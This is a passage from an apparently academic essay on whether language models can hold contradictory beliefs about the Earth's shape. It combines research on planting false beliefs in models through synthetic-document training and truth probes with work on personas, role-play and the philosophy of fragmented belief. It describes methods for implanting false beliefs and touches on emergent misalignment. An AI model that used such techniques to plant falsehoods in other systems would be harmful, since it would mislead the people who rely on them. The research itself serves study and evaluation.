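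- **Internal representation** is whether the model represents the claim as it represents things it learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues tested this with probes.

Document training did well on all three measures for most claims. Models applied the claims in new tasks and defended them in arguments, and thinking for longer made little difference. Claims placed in the instructions also affected answers to indirect questions, but models often abandoned these claims when challenged. Direct editing performed poorly throughout.

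A probe can classify a claim as true even when the model abandons that claim under pressure, which is another reason not to equate a probe's reading with a belief. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. For most of them, it classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. It did so both for claims planted through document training and for claims that were only in the instructions, even though the model often abandoned the latter when pressed.

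For a stricter test, they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell false claims from true ones, planted or not, and tested them on claims left out of the training. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events and looked the same as genuine knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a planted false claim can look different from a true one inside the model without the model disbelieving it. Their false documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording. The researchers also planted true claims, which was a partial safeguard because the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting that a claim had been planted.

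### What planting a flat Earth would involve

The claims fell into four groups by plausibility, and a flat Earth would belong in the least plausible group, which Slocum and colleagues call egregious. Their example is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by eight instead of four. These claims were the hardest to plant. When the researchers showed a model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real, it usually didn't choose the false one. Even the ordinary truth probe didn't classify the most egregious claims as true.

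The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model trained on 40,000 flat-Earth documents would probably behave similarly. It might describe a flat Earth when asked about geography, but point out the error when asked to check a flat-Earth pamphlet. This is closer to believing both claims than anything that follows from next-token probabilities, because each claim would guide the model in some tasks. The state is also fragile, because a request to check the text can undo it even after millions of words of one-sided training.

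Successful planting seems to replace a belief rather than add a second one. For the more plausible claims, the probe classified the original fact as false after the new claim was successfully planted. If someone managed to deeply plant the belief that the Earth is flat, we should expect the model to stop representing the Earth as round.

Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer. The lower the probability it gave the false answer, the less successful planting that belief tended to be (r² was near 0.6 for most measures). A low probability was therefore a sign that the belief would be hard to create, whereas the argument about the Earth treats a low probability for "flat" as a weak belief.

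Ordinary training text also contains flat-Earth writing, but much of it is easy to recognise as the work of a certain kind of author. Another of the experiments suggests why such writing may not change a model's view of the Earth. When Slocum and colleagues labelled their documents as false, the labels weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. But when they trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true, the model didn't come to believe the claim at all. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary, truthful answers. A model could learn to write flat-Earth rants in the same way.

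In the newest work, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a separate model for every claim. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document came after a prompt that stated its claim in a marked slot. They wanted the model to believe whatever anyone later put in that slot. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new claims without citing the prompt as its source in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training.

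Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden disbelief by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal states while it answered. The original model showed clear signs of rejecting the false claims, but the trained model treated them much like true ones. However, the trained model abandoned the false claims under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim, and it again did poorly on egregious claims. The absence of internal signs of disbelief therefore doesn't establish that a model firmly believes a claim.

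Training on documents about a single claim also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones. If a model trained this way accepted that the Earth is flat, researchers would have to check whether it had acquired a belief about the Earth or had become less able to tell fact from fiction in general.

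## Which entity would hold the belief

If one person believes that the Earth is round and another believes that it is flat, they disagree, but neither holds contradictory beliefs. The argument's fifth premise is that a model's two supposed beliefs belong to the same believer. The three main candidates for that believer are the model's weights (the stored numbers that training produces and that every conversation with the model shares), a single running conversation, and the persona (the character that is speaking).

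The choice matters because a company may run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once. In one, the model explains eclipses to a child, and in another it writes lines for a flat-Earther in a play. The same weights produce both texts, in different conversations and as different characters.

### Predicting what a flat-Earther says

*GPT-3, belief, and consistency* contrasts school science texts with flat-Earth rants, and adds that a model able to recognise an author's style might appear to take on that author's beliefs. Andreas (2022) developed this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*, arguing that a model can infer from a text what its author is probably like, including the author's beliefs and goals, and use this to predict what comes next.

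Suppose a base model receives one of two openings. One is from a textbook: "Unit 4: Our Planet. In shape, the Earth is". The other is from a rant: "They have lied to you since primary school. The Earth is". Suppose also that 1% of people who write about the Earth's shape are flat-Earthers, and that a flat-Earther is 500 times as likely as anyone else to write the rant's opening. The odds that a flat-Earther wrote it are then 500 to 99, a probability of about 0.835. If flat-Earthers continue with "flat" 80% of the time and other authors do so 0.1% of the time, the model should give "flat" a probability of

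0.835 × 0.8 + 0.165 × 0.001 ≈ 0.67.

If a flat-Earther is 500 times *less* likely than anyone else to write the textbook's opening, the same calculation gives "flat" a probability of about 0.001.

All of these made-up numbers describe authors, and none is a probability that the Earth is flat. A novelist can make the same kind of prediction when writing a crank's dialogue, without sharing the crank's beliefs. Actors don't need to share their characters' beliefs either. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, give the example of Hamlet, who kills Polonius because he thinks Polonius is Claudius. The actor playing Hamlet doesn't believe this.

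A novelist also has their own view, and the two predictions don't tell us whether the model does. An old test of GPT-3 gives a little evidence that it might. In *Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves*, a blogger gave GPT-3 a passage about polar bears living only on tropical islands. GPT-3 added that the bears enjoy eating coconuts and that their scientific name is *Ursus tropicalis*. But when the blogger put the passage in quotation marks and followed it with "The passage above is", GPT-3 gave "false" a probability of 86%.

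Even if "false" is just the most likely comment on such a passage, as a reader objected, GPT-3 still had to distinguish the passage from one that people would call true. It could continue a false text while carrying information that the text was false, as we would expect of a novelist.

### Role-play without a believer

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a language model as a simulator that can play an endless range of characters and has no beliefs or goals of its own. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no one behind the characters.

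They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is similarly unsettled. At the start of a conversation many characters fit the text, and each new sentence rules some of them out. (They note that a chatbot could fix its object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Models that reason before answering can do this, so the comparison fits them less well.)

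The account applies to true and false statements alike. Suppose a chatbot's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, it doesn't literally believe this, but is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from 2018, who would believe it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that says the Earth is round is playing someone who believes that. On this account, the model believes neither that the Earth is round nor that it is flat, so it has no contradictory beliefs.

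Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They say it is unclear how far their account applies after further training, which may make the simulator harder to distinguish from its characters. This is a large gap, because nearly everyone who uses a language model today uses a post-trained one.

### Playing a role and realising it

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), thinks there is something we talk to, and that it has at least "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief whenever it would count as having a belief under interpretationism, but Chalmers doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He accepts that even simple systems have them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the home.

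Chalmers rejects the weights as the holder of these states because they are abstract, they don't change during a conversation, and the model's behavior varies too much between conversations. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation can move between servers in different cities while each server handles many conversations. He settles on what he calls a thread, a series of runs in which each run inherits the conversation so far. The textbook and the rant would be two threads, so even if one quasi-believed that the Earth is round and the other that it is flat, neither would hold both quasi-beliefs.

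He also disputes the comparison with actors. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". One reading is that an actor playing Hamlet has a life and opinions of his own, but in Claude's case there may be no opinions other than the assistant's apparent ones.

Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's persona selection model, questioned the distinction. A model can also continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born. It seems odd to say the model realises Kennedy, and if it only realises its conception of Kennedy, that sounds a lot like role-play. So anyone who says the model realises the assistant has to explain how the assistant differs from Kennedy.

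The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that a model's quasi-beliefs are predictions rather than psychological states, because a request to play a villain reverses them at once. A flat-Earth speech written on request isn't a good example of such a reversal, since interpretationists can say the model is following an instruction. The objection is stronger when a character changes gradually during a conversation without anyone asking for a performance.

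### The assistant as a character

According to Anthropic's persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic thinks it is sensible to attribute beliefs to this character, as we do with people in a story, but risky to attribute them to the language model itself.

One of its examples is a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To complete the story, the model had to keep track of what David knew and Linda didn't. The two characters have conflicting beliefs about what David intends, but nobody would conclude that the model has contradictory beliefs about it.

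This view is close to that of Shanahan and colleagues, but Berger and Dung point out that it makes a more definite claim about what happens inside the model, which is that internal representations of characters drive the model's behaviour. It also leaves open whether the model contains any agent besides the characters. The possibilities range from a model that is like an operating system, running the Assistant without aims of its own, to an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. Only a view towards the second extreme would allow the model to have an opinion about the Earth that differs from the Assistant's.

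Even one character can contradict itself. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said this was incorrect and then, in the same reply, that it was correct. Anthropic's best guess is that the model had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and that it is knowledgeable. Anthropic compares the result to an actor following inconsistent stage directions. We can't attribute this contradiction to two speakers, as we can with the textbook and the rant. But the reply corrected itself within a sentence, which looks more like a muddled answer than two settled beliefs.

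### One conversation, several minds

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates using evidence about how models work internally. One candidate they take seriously is the virtual instance, which is one model's part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on.

They argue that more than a transcript holds a conversation together. As a model processes each token, it stores internal results that later steps can use. For example, when Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and then shaped the words leading up to "rabbit". A stored plan like this is at least similar to an intention.

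Beckmann and Butlin therefore disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a chatbot switches between models during a conversation, as some do. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it has to process the transcript and compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers considers it one thread. If one model said "round" and its replacement said "flat", Chalmers would say that a single subject had said both, and Beckmann and Butlin would say that two subjects disagreed.

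They also propose two views based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, so a conversation in which the persona changes contains more than one mind. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a given persona, wherever it appears. The Assistant would then be one mind across all of a model's conversations.

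Part of the evidence comes from a small experiment on Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the internal states stored from its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, but left the transcript unchanged. After this edit, the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. The persona had therefore persisted partly through the stored internal states, not only through the text.

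Of their three views, only the model-persona view implies that statements in separate conversations could amount to one mind contradicting itself. If the Assistant sincerely told one user that the Earth was round and another that it was flat, the same mind would have said both. The textbook and the rant wouldn't count as such a contradiction, because the Assistant isn't speaking in either.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects to inferring a subject from a persona. Researchers can repeatedly activate the same disposition, such as a tendency to flatter, without showing that one persisting subject has it each time. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled the matter. They say their persona views require personas to have fairly sharp boundaries inside the model, and the evidence for such boundaries is still preliminary.

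### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

If a model took on the beliefs of each character it played, playing a flat-Earther might make it temporarily believe that the Earth is flat. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models take on their characters' beliefs, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. The characters were ten real historical people, including Darwin, and five typical figures from past eras.

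For each character, they compared two kinds of statement, both false by modern standards. "Era-believed" statements are ones the character would have accepted, such as the claim by Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. "Era-false" statements are on the same topics, but the character would have rejected them. For Aristotle, "the Sun orbits the Earth" would be era-believed, while "the Earth is flat" would be era-false, since he argued that it was a sphere. If a model only became more tolerant of falsehoods in general, its tolerance should increase equally for both kinds.

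The researchers used probes to measure how true the model internally represented each statement to be, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also presented a claim people believed in the era as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a further test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

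When a prompt described the character, the model identified itself as that character every time, but how it represented the truth changed little. The table gives the results for three kinds of further training. Ordinary character training used 300 answers written in character. Deep character training started from a written account of the character's worldview and also trained the model to describe itself in character. The third kind, included for comparison, used narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice. Such training makes a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

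| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character training | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deep character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe reading in the last row is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The change was largest for these statements. The other two rows concern different falsehoods.

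After ordinary character training, the average probe reading was 0.43 for era-believed claims, which are false but were accepted in the character's time, and 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are still true. The model often withdrew era-believed claims while staying in character, whereas it stood by the true ones 65% of the time. Playing the character still had some effect, because the model defended era-believed claims more often than era-false ones, which it stood by only 0.5% of the time, and probe readings were also higher for the era-believed claims.

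Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge the usual doubt about whether probes detect belief, but the probe readings and the model's behavior support each other to some extent. The model defended about 27% of claims with a probe reading one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below.

The study didn't test a flat-Earther character, but its results suggest that a model asked to play one would say the Earth is flat while continuing to represent the claim as false. Deep character training might change that. It increased how often the model denied modern truths that people in the character's era couldn't have known, by 37.5 percentage points. A model trained this deeply to be a flat-Earther might therefore stop believing that the Earth is round as it came to believe that it is flat.

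Beckmann and Butlin describe other work in which the internal direction that separates true from false claims did depend on the persona. They reconcile the findings by distinguishing personas from roles. Darwin is a shallow role that the model can play while the Assistant persona remains active, whereas emergent misalignment replaces that persona with another. On that account, a chatbot reciting a flat-Earth speech on request is still the Assistant, which believes the Earth is round.

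### Does a model act on what its persona is said to believe?

If a model only predicts what its persona would say, then telling it that the persona is wrong about something should make it give the wrong answer. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a test of this. The researchers trained the model on invented documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. For example, some documents said Qwen3 believes that a certain enzyme complex doesn't need lipoic acid, though in fact it does. The researchers then asked the model about Qwen3's beliefs and, separately, about the enzyme complex.

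A pure predictor should give the false answer when its instructions identify it as Qwen and the true answer when they identify it as Claude. A model that is itself an honest assistant should give the true answer under either name, because it has learned which answer is true.

The results fell between the two. Under every set of instructions, the model reported that Qwen3 held the false belief. It adopted the belief more often when told that it was Qwen, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen. In one pair of answers, which the researchers picked because they were extreme, "Qwen" said that the enzyme complex works without lipoic acid and cited made-up research, while "Claude" said that it can't. The model adopted falsehoods much less often when they could hurt someone, such as a claim about when a toxic gas can form. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training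 the model on them, it didn't adopt the false beliefs at all.

The researchers had expected a stronger effect, and concluded that the model is mostly well described as Qwen3. They also note that the model may have treated "you are Qwen" as an instruction to act like the Qwen in the documents. Still, the argument about the Earth doesn't account for cases like the lipoic acid answers, in which the same weights affirmed a claim under one name and denied it under another. Under both names, the model could report that the claim was false.

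### Whether the assistant's view is the model's own

A critic could say that talk of many characters is out of date. Companies now put great effort into training one character, the assistant, and its views appear in almost every context, so perhaps we should treat them as the model's own.

Anthropic found evidence for this when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that was about to announce the result of a coin toss. Heads meant that the model would have to solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model it was built from gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected a prediction about something that the Assistant wasn't saying and couldn't control.

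Defenders of the persona accounts can reply that much still depends on the setting. When Anthropic gave the later Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model treated them as part of a data file and completed the file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Long conversations can also draw a model away from the assistant persona, as in the "ghost in the machine" case.

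I think the critic is probably right about most everyday use, where the assistant persona is stable enough that its answers are the best guide to what the model believes, if it believes anything. But this doesn't support the argument that the model believes the Earth is both round and flat. If the Assistant's view is the model's own, the model believes that the Earth is round and can write the flat-Earth rant without believing it. For the model to hold contradictory beliefs, the rant would also have to express the model's own view, and both views would have to belong to one mind, perhaps one that keeps separate bodies of belief for different occasions, as fragmentation allows.

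## What it takes to hold contradictory beliefs

Fragmentation is one answer to the question of what it would take for a person or a machine to believe both a claim and its negation. Three states are easy to confuse. A person might believe the single claim that the Earth is both round and not round. They might believe that it is round and also believe that it isn't, without ever combining the two beliefs. Or they might be undecided.

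People who are undecided, people who hold two contradictory beliefs separately, and people who believe a contradiction would bet differently. Suppose one ticket returns $1 if the Earth is round and another returns $1 if it isn't. An undecided person would pay about 50 cents for either. A person with two unconnected beliefs might pay 90 cents for the "round" ticket at work and 90 cents for the "not round" ticket at home, and would lose 80 cents whatever the Earth's shape. Only someone who believed the contradiction itself would pay 90 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the Earth is both round and not round.

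A model that splits its probability between "round" and "flat" in a single context looks most like an undecided person, even if its probabilities are degrees of belief. To hold contradictory beliefs, it would at least need two unconnected beliefs, one that the Earth is round and another that it is flat.

### The case against contradictory beliefs

Aristotle thought that nobody could hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, calls this the psychological principle of non-contradiction and rejects every argument he finds for it.

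Aristotle argued that nobody can believe something and its negation at the same time, because nothing can have contrary properties at the same time. He treated beliefs as properties of a mind, and took believing something and believing its negation to be contrary properties. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz replied that two propositions can contradict each other without the states of believing them excluding each other. Similarly, a page can contain both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is not round", although the two sentences can't both be true.

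Ruth Barcan Marcus, a modern defender of the principle that nobody can believe a contradiction, held that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Nobody can act as if it were both raining and not raining, so on her view nobody can believe that it is both. This is a fairly good argument that nobody can believe a single contradictory claim, but it is much weaker against the possibility of two separate, conflicting beliefs, because a person can pack an umbrella as if it were raining and then hang out the washing as if it weren't.

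Other defenders limit the principle to contradictions the believer has noticed. The logician Wilfrid Hodges thought no one could fully believe two things while knowing that they are inconsistent. Tarnowski finds this circular because it assumes that people drop a belief once they learn it is false, which already rules out believing something while also believing that it is false. He also offers the counterexample of a patient who had the delusion that he was dead. When his doctor asked whether a dead man could speak, the patient saw that his claim was illogical but couldn't stop thinking it.

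Interpretationists have a different reason for accepting the principle. W. V. Quine observed that if someone answers "yes and no" to a question, we assume they are taking the question in two senses. Donald Davidson made this a general rule for interpreting people. Daniel Dennett compared a theory of belief that tolerates some contradictions to a rule of chess that permits a few illegal moves. He thought that when people go wrong, we should stop explaining their behavior by their beliefs and look for a malfunction, such as a lapse of memory.

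Tarnowski replies that some errors are too persistent for that. In a 1969 study by Peter Wason, 12% of participants in a logic puzzle kept a wrong answer through every stage of correction, even after the experimenter told them it was wrong. Reinterpreting people's words doesn't always help either, since the patient who says he is dead seems to use "dead" normally when he isn't talking about himself.

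None of this is decisive. Some philosophers think that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs, and a stubborn error in a puzzle may be a single false belief. But the principle is hard to accept for unnoticed contradictions, since people can't correct a conflict they are unaware of.

Sometimes people with contradictory beliefs couldn't notice the contradiction by thinking harder. Frances (1999), in *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles*, describes Peter, who has heard of a philosopher called Hellman and a pianist called Hellman and doesn't realise that they are the same man. Peter thinks that the pianist lives in Minneapolis and that the philosopher doesn't. Frances concludes that Peter is rational and has contradictory beliefs about where Hellman lives. Some philosophers reply that Peter's thoughts don't conflict from his own point of view. Either way,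 the case depends on Peter not knowing that the pianist is the philosopher, but a language model is unlikely to think that astronomers and flat-Earthers are discussing different planets.

### A mind in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis says he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the first two claims are true, the street and the railway differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so they can't be roughly parallel.

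Lewis explains that his beliefs were split into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the claim about the street's direction, another contained the claim about the railway's direction, and both contained the claim that the street and the railway were parallel. He believed each claim but never all three together, because no fragment contained them all. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded instead that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

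In classical logic, a contradiction implies every claim, yet people with inconsistent beliefs don't believe everything. On Lewis's account, their beliefs are divided into fragments, and they don't combine premises from different fragments. A fragment does contain whatever follows from any single premise in it, so one containing "the Earth is flat" would also contain "the Earth is not round". If another fragment of the same mind contained "the Earth is round", that mind would believe both claims without believing the contradiction that the Earth is both round and not round.

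In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan develops this into a research programme. Philosophers often compare a person's beliefs to a map that the person steers by. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's suggestion that beliefs are more like an atlas, whose different pages guide different activities.

Lewis didn't act like someone who thought that Princeton had an impossible geometry. In Egan's elaboration of the case, Lewis points across the street when someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, and along the tracks when someone asks him on the train. Each answer makes sense on a consistent map. A single inconsistent map might seem a simpler account of his beliefs, but it would predict neither answer.

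Two fragments can also be active at the same moment. Egan imagines a chess player who makes expert moves while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. New information may also reach only some fragments. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when the power went out, and he went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same power. He knew how computers worked but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

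### Information for some tasks and not others

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe fragmented minds with access tables. Each row pairs a situation with the information that the person can immediately use in it. For example, when asked who lives in apartment 23-H, Jack can't say, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in 23-H. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether Jack believes that Ogden lives there, because "yes" would lead us to expect that he can answer both questions, and "no" that he can answer neither.

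Their most useful example for the claim about the Earth is a witness to a crime. She picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but describes a fat man with no beard to a sketch artist. She is confident in both tasks, so she isn't undecided. A second witness does the reverse, picking beardless men and describing a bearded one. Saying that each witness "believes both" is at best incomplete, because it leaves out the difference between them.

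The same goes for language models. Here are simplified access tables for two imaginary models that someone might describe as believing both that the Earth is round and that it is flat.

| Task | Model A uses | Model B uses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the Earth's shape | The Earth is round | The Earth is flat |
| Planning a flight from Santiago to Sydney | The Earth is flat | The Earth is round |

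An airline would have good reason to prefer Model B, and a school would prefer Model A.

Lewis requires less for belief than Elga and Rayo do. For him, it is enough that one fragment contains the claim. Elga and Rayo reject this and think we should attribute a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. A model that used "flat" only when planning flights would believe that the Earth is flat by Lewis's standard, but probably not by theirs.

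### Are fragments real?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments don't correspond to anything psychological. Which memories come to mind depends on things like cues and recent use, and these vary even among memories in the same system. A picture of an octopus may bring back what someone knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, although one memory system stores both. The boundaries between fragments would therefore cut across the divisions psychologists have found.

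He also thinks the theory explains nothing. It predicts that people will act on a belief when its fragment is active. But "active" just means that the fragment is guiding what the person does, so the prediction is only that people act on a belief when they act on it.

Finally, Norby argues that the theory can't distinguish belief from pretence or from going along with a claim. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but instead of correcting them, you talk as if it were. You are then acting, in some circumstances, as if the tooth were gold, which is all the theory requires for you to believe that it is.

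Elga and Rayo have a reasonable reply to the first two objections. An access table describes what information a person can use, not the mechanism that makes it available, much as decision theory describes degrees of confidence but not how the brain stores them. A table with a separate row for every occasion would be trivial, but it explains something when a few broad rows account for a lot of behaviour. If Model A's table correctly predicted how the model would plan a hundred new routes, it would be more than a list of what the model had already done.

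Their stricter standard for belief also helps with the third objection. The person who lets the remark about the gold tooth pass wouldn't tell the police to look for a man with a gold tooth, so they lack much of the behaviour that goes with the belief. But a thorough pretence could include that behaviour too, so Norby's objection is particularly serious for language models, which are very good at playing along.

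### Testing people for inconsistent beliefs

Evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time is surprisingly scarce. Surveys once suggested that people who thought Princess Diana had been murdered were more likely to think she had faked her death. Later work found that almost all the correlation came from people who rejected both theories.

*Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) sets three criteria for a true case of holding contradictory beliefs. The person must give inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything new in between. The answers must plausibly be beliefs, not guesses. And the person must acknowledge the inconsistency, which rules out a misunderstanding of the questions.

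In the first study, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Anyone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" is inconsistent. Half of the design used this order, with the question about whales' hair before the questions that could help answer it. The other half reversed the order, so that participants already had the relevant facts in mind. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent.

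In the unhelpful order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the helpful order. The researchers then showed participants all their answers together and let them change any. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to want to change an answer.

The second study, with 274 participants, tested whether people gave inconsistent answers only because they had changed how they understood the questions. Each participant answered one set like the whale questions and one set with a deliberate ambiguity. For example, people may agree that all ducks lay eggs and then deny that male ducks do, because they first took the question to be about kinds of duck. Among those who gave inconsistent answers, 42% blamed the inconsistency on their own answers in sets like the whale questions, but only 8% did so in the ambiguous sets.

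About 8% of all participants in the second study met all three criteria: they gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them, and blamed their answers rather than the questions. Sommer and Lombrozo consider this a very conservative estimate.

The study is good evidence that ordinary people hold inconsistent beliefs about things they have no motive to be wrong about. It doesn't quite show that anyone believes a claim and its negation, because the participants with inconsistent answers about whales denied that whales have hair, which followed from two of their other answers, but didn't also assert that whales have hair.

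Sommer and Lombrozo also doubt that fragments explain the results. All three whale questions should belong to one fragment if fragments correspond to topics, and fragments explain nothing if each statement has its own. They suggest that inconsistency needs no special explanation, because nobody can check all their beliefs against each other and people only correct conflicts between beliefs that come to mind together. A defender of access tables could accept this, since the tables don't specify a mechanism.

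### Applying the criteria to a model

A model may answer "round" in one context and "flat" in a flat-Earth rant only because it is predicting what the rant's author would write. A better candidate for fragmentation would be a model that explains eclipses correctly and then, without being asked to pretend, plans flights on a flat map. The model that researchers trained on a false law of gravity came close to this, because it relied on the law in some tasks and rejected it in others.

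The criterion that **nothing new is learned between answers** is easy to fail within one conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. A model's own reasoning can also change its answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

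But researchers can meet this criterion more strictly with a model than with a person. They can copy a conversation and give each copy a different task, so that neither copy sees the other's answer. The tasks mustn't contain arguments about the Earth's shape, and the researchers would have to repeat each one many times, since a single "flat" could be due to chance. If the model reliably answered "round" in one task and "flat" in the other, it would have had both dispositions before either task began.

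It is harder to establish that the answers are beliefs and not guesses. Getting the same answer every time isn't enough. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a test on 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When the researchers added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They propose checking whether the model also answers related questions consistently.

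*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring how well a belief holds up across a model's wider system of beliefs. This stability provides information that probability doesn't. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, among beliefs to which the model gave the same probability, the less stable ones tended to shift more when a user repeatedly challenged them.

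To believe both that the Earth is round and that it is flat, a model would have to reason consistently from each answer. In the context where it says "flat", it should also draw the conclusions about horizons, time zones and flight paths that follow from a flat Earth. A model skillfully playing a flat-Earther would do the same, so researchers would also need internal evidence that the model represents the flat Earth as true in that context. Current probes aren't reliable enough to show whether it does.

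No existing test can properly establish whether a model meets the remaining criterion, that it **acknowledges the inconsistency**. A model will readily say that "round" and "flat" conflict and that it was wrong to say "flat", but it may say so only because people usually do when someone points out a mistake. Researchers could show a model conflicting answers that it never gave and see whether it apologises for them too. If it does, its acknowledgement is weak evidence that it meets the criterion. They could also use the duck questions to see whether it distinguishes a misunderstanding from an error. Passing both checks would be encouraging, although a model could learn to make these distinctions without having any beliefs to revise.

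### How a fragment differs from a persona

A fragment is a body of information that a believer relies on for some of its own purposes. A persona has a voice and apparent aims as well, and its apparent beliefs needn't be the model's. If a model switches to a flat map while still trying to find the user the shortest flight, that suggests a fragment, whereas a rant about a cover-up by space agencies suggests a persona.

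Showing the model both of its answers should also help distinguish fragmented beliefs from role-play. Lewis revised his beliefs once he saw that they conflicted, but an actor who notices that Hamlet's beliefs differ from his own has nothing to revise. So a fragmented model should correct one of its answers, while a model that had been playing a part should be able to say so and keep its own view. This test has the same weakness as the criterion of acknowledgement, because the model may only be saying what sounds appropriate.

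It is also unclear when two fragments become two believers. Beckmann and Butlin explain that several philosophers use coherence to decide which parts of a model's activity belong to one mind. If coherence were the only test, contradictory beliefs would be impossible by definition, because every contradiction would be a reason to count two minds. That would be a poor rule for people, since nobody thinks Lewis was two people because his beliefs conflicted. Egan grants that there may be extreme cases in which two agents share a body, such as when one controls it by day and the other by night, but says the boundary is hard to draw. We would need some reason besides agreement to treat both of a model's answers as coming from the same believer, such as shared aims, or a memory of one task that the model uses in the other.

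## Whether models keep to what they say about the Earth

A model can also contradict itself within one conversation, by saying at the start that the Earth is round and later agreeing that it is flat. This might seem the clearest case of one believer holding both beliefs, because the model still has its first answer in its input when it gives the second. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, were among the first to study such reversals. They noted that earlier research had mostly tested models with a single message, whereas beliefs can change over a longer conversation.

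### Five facts under pressure

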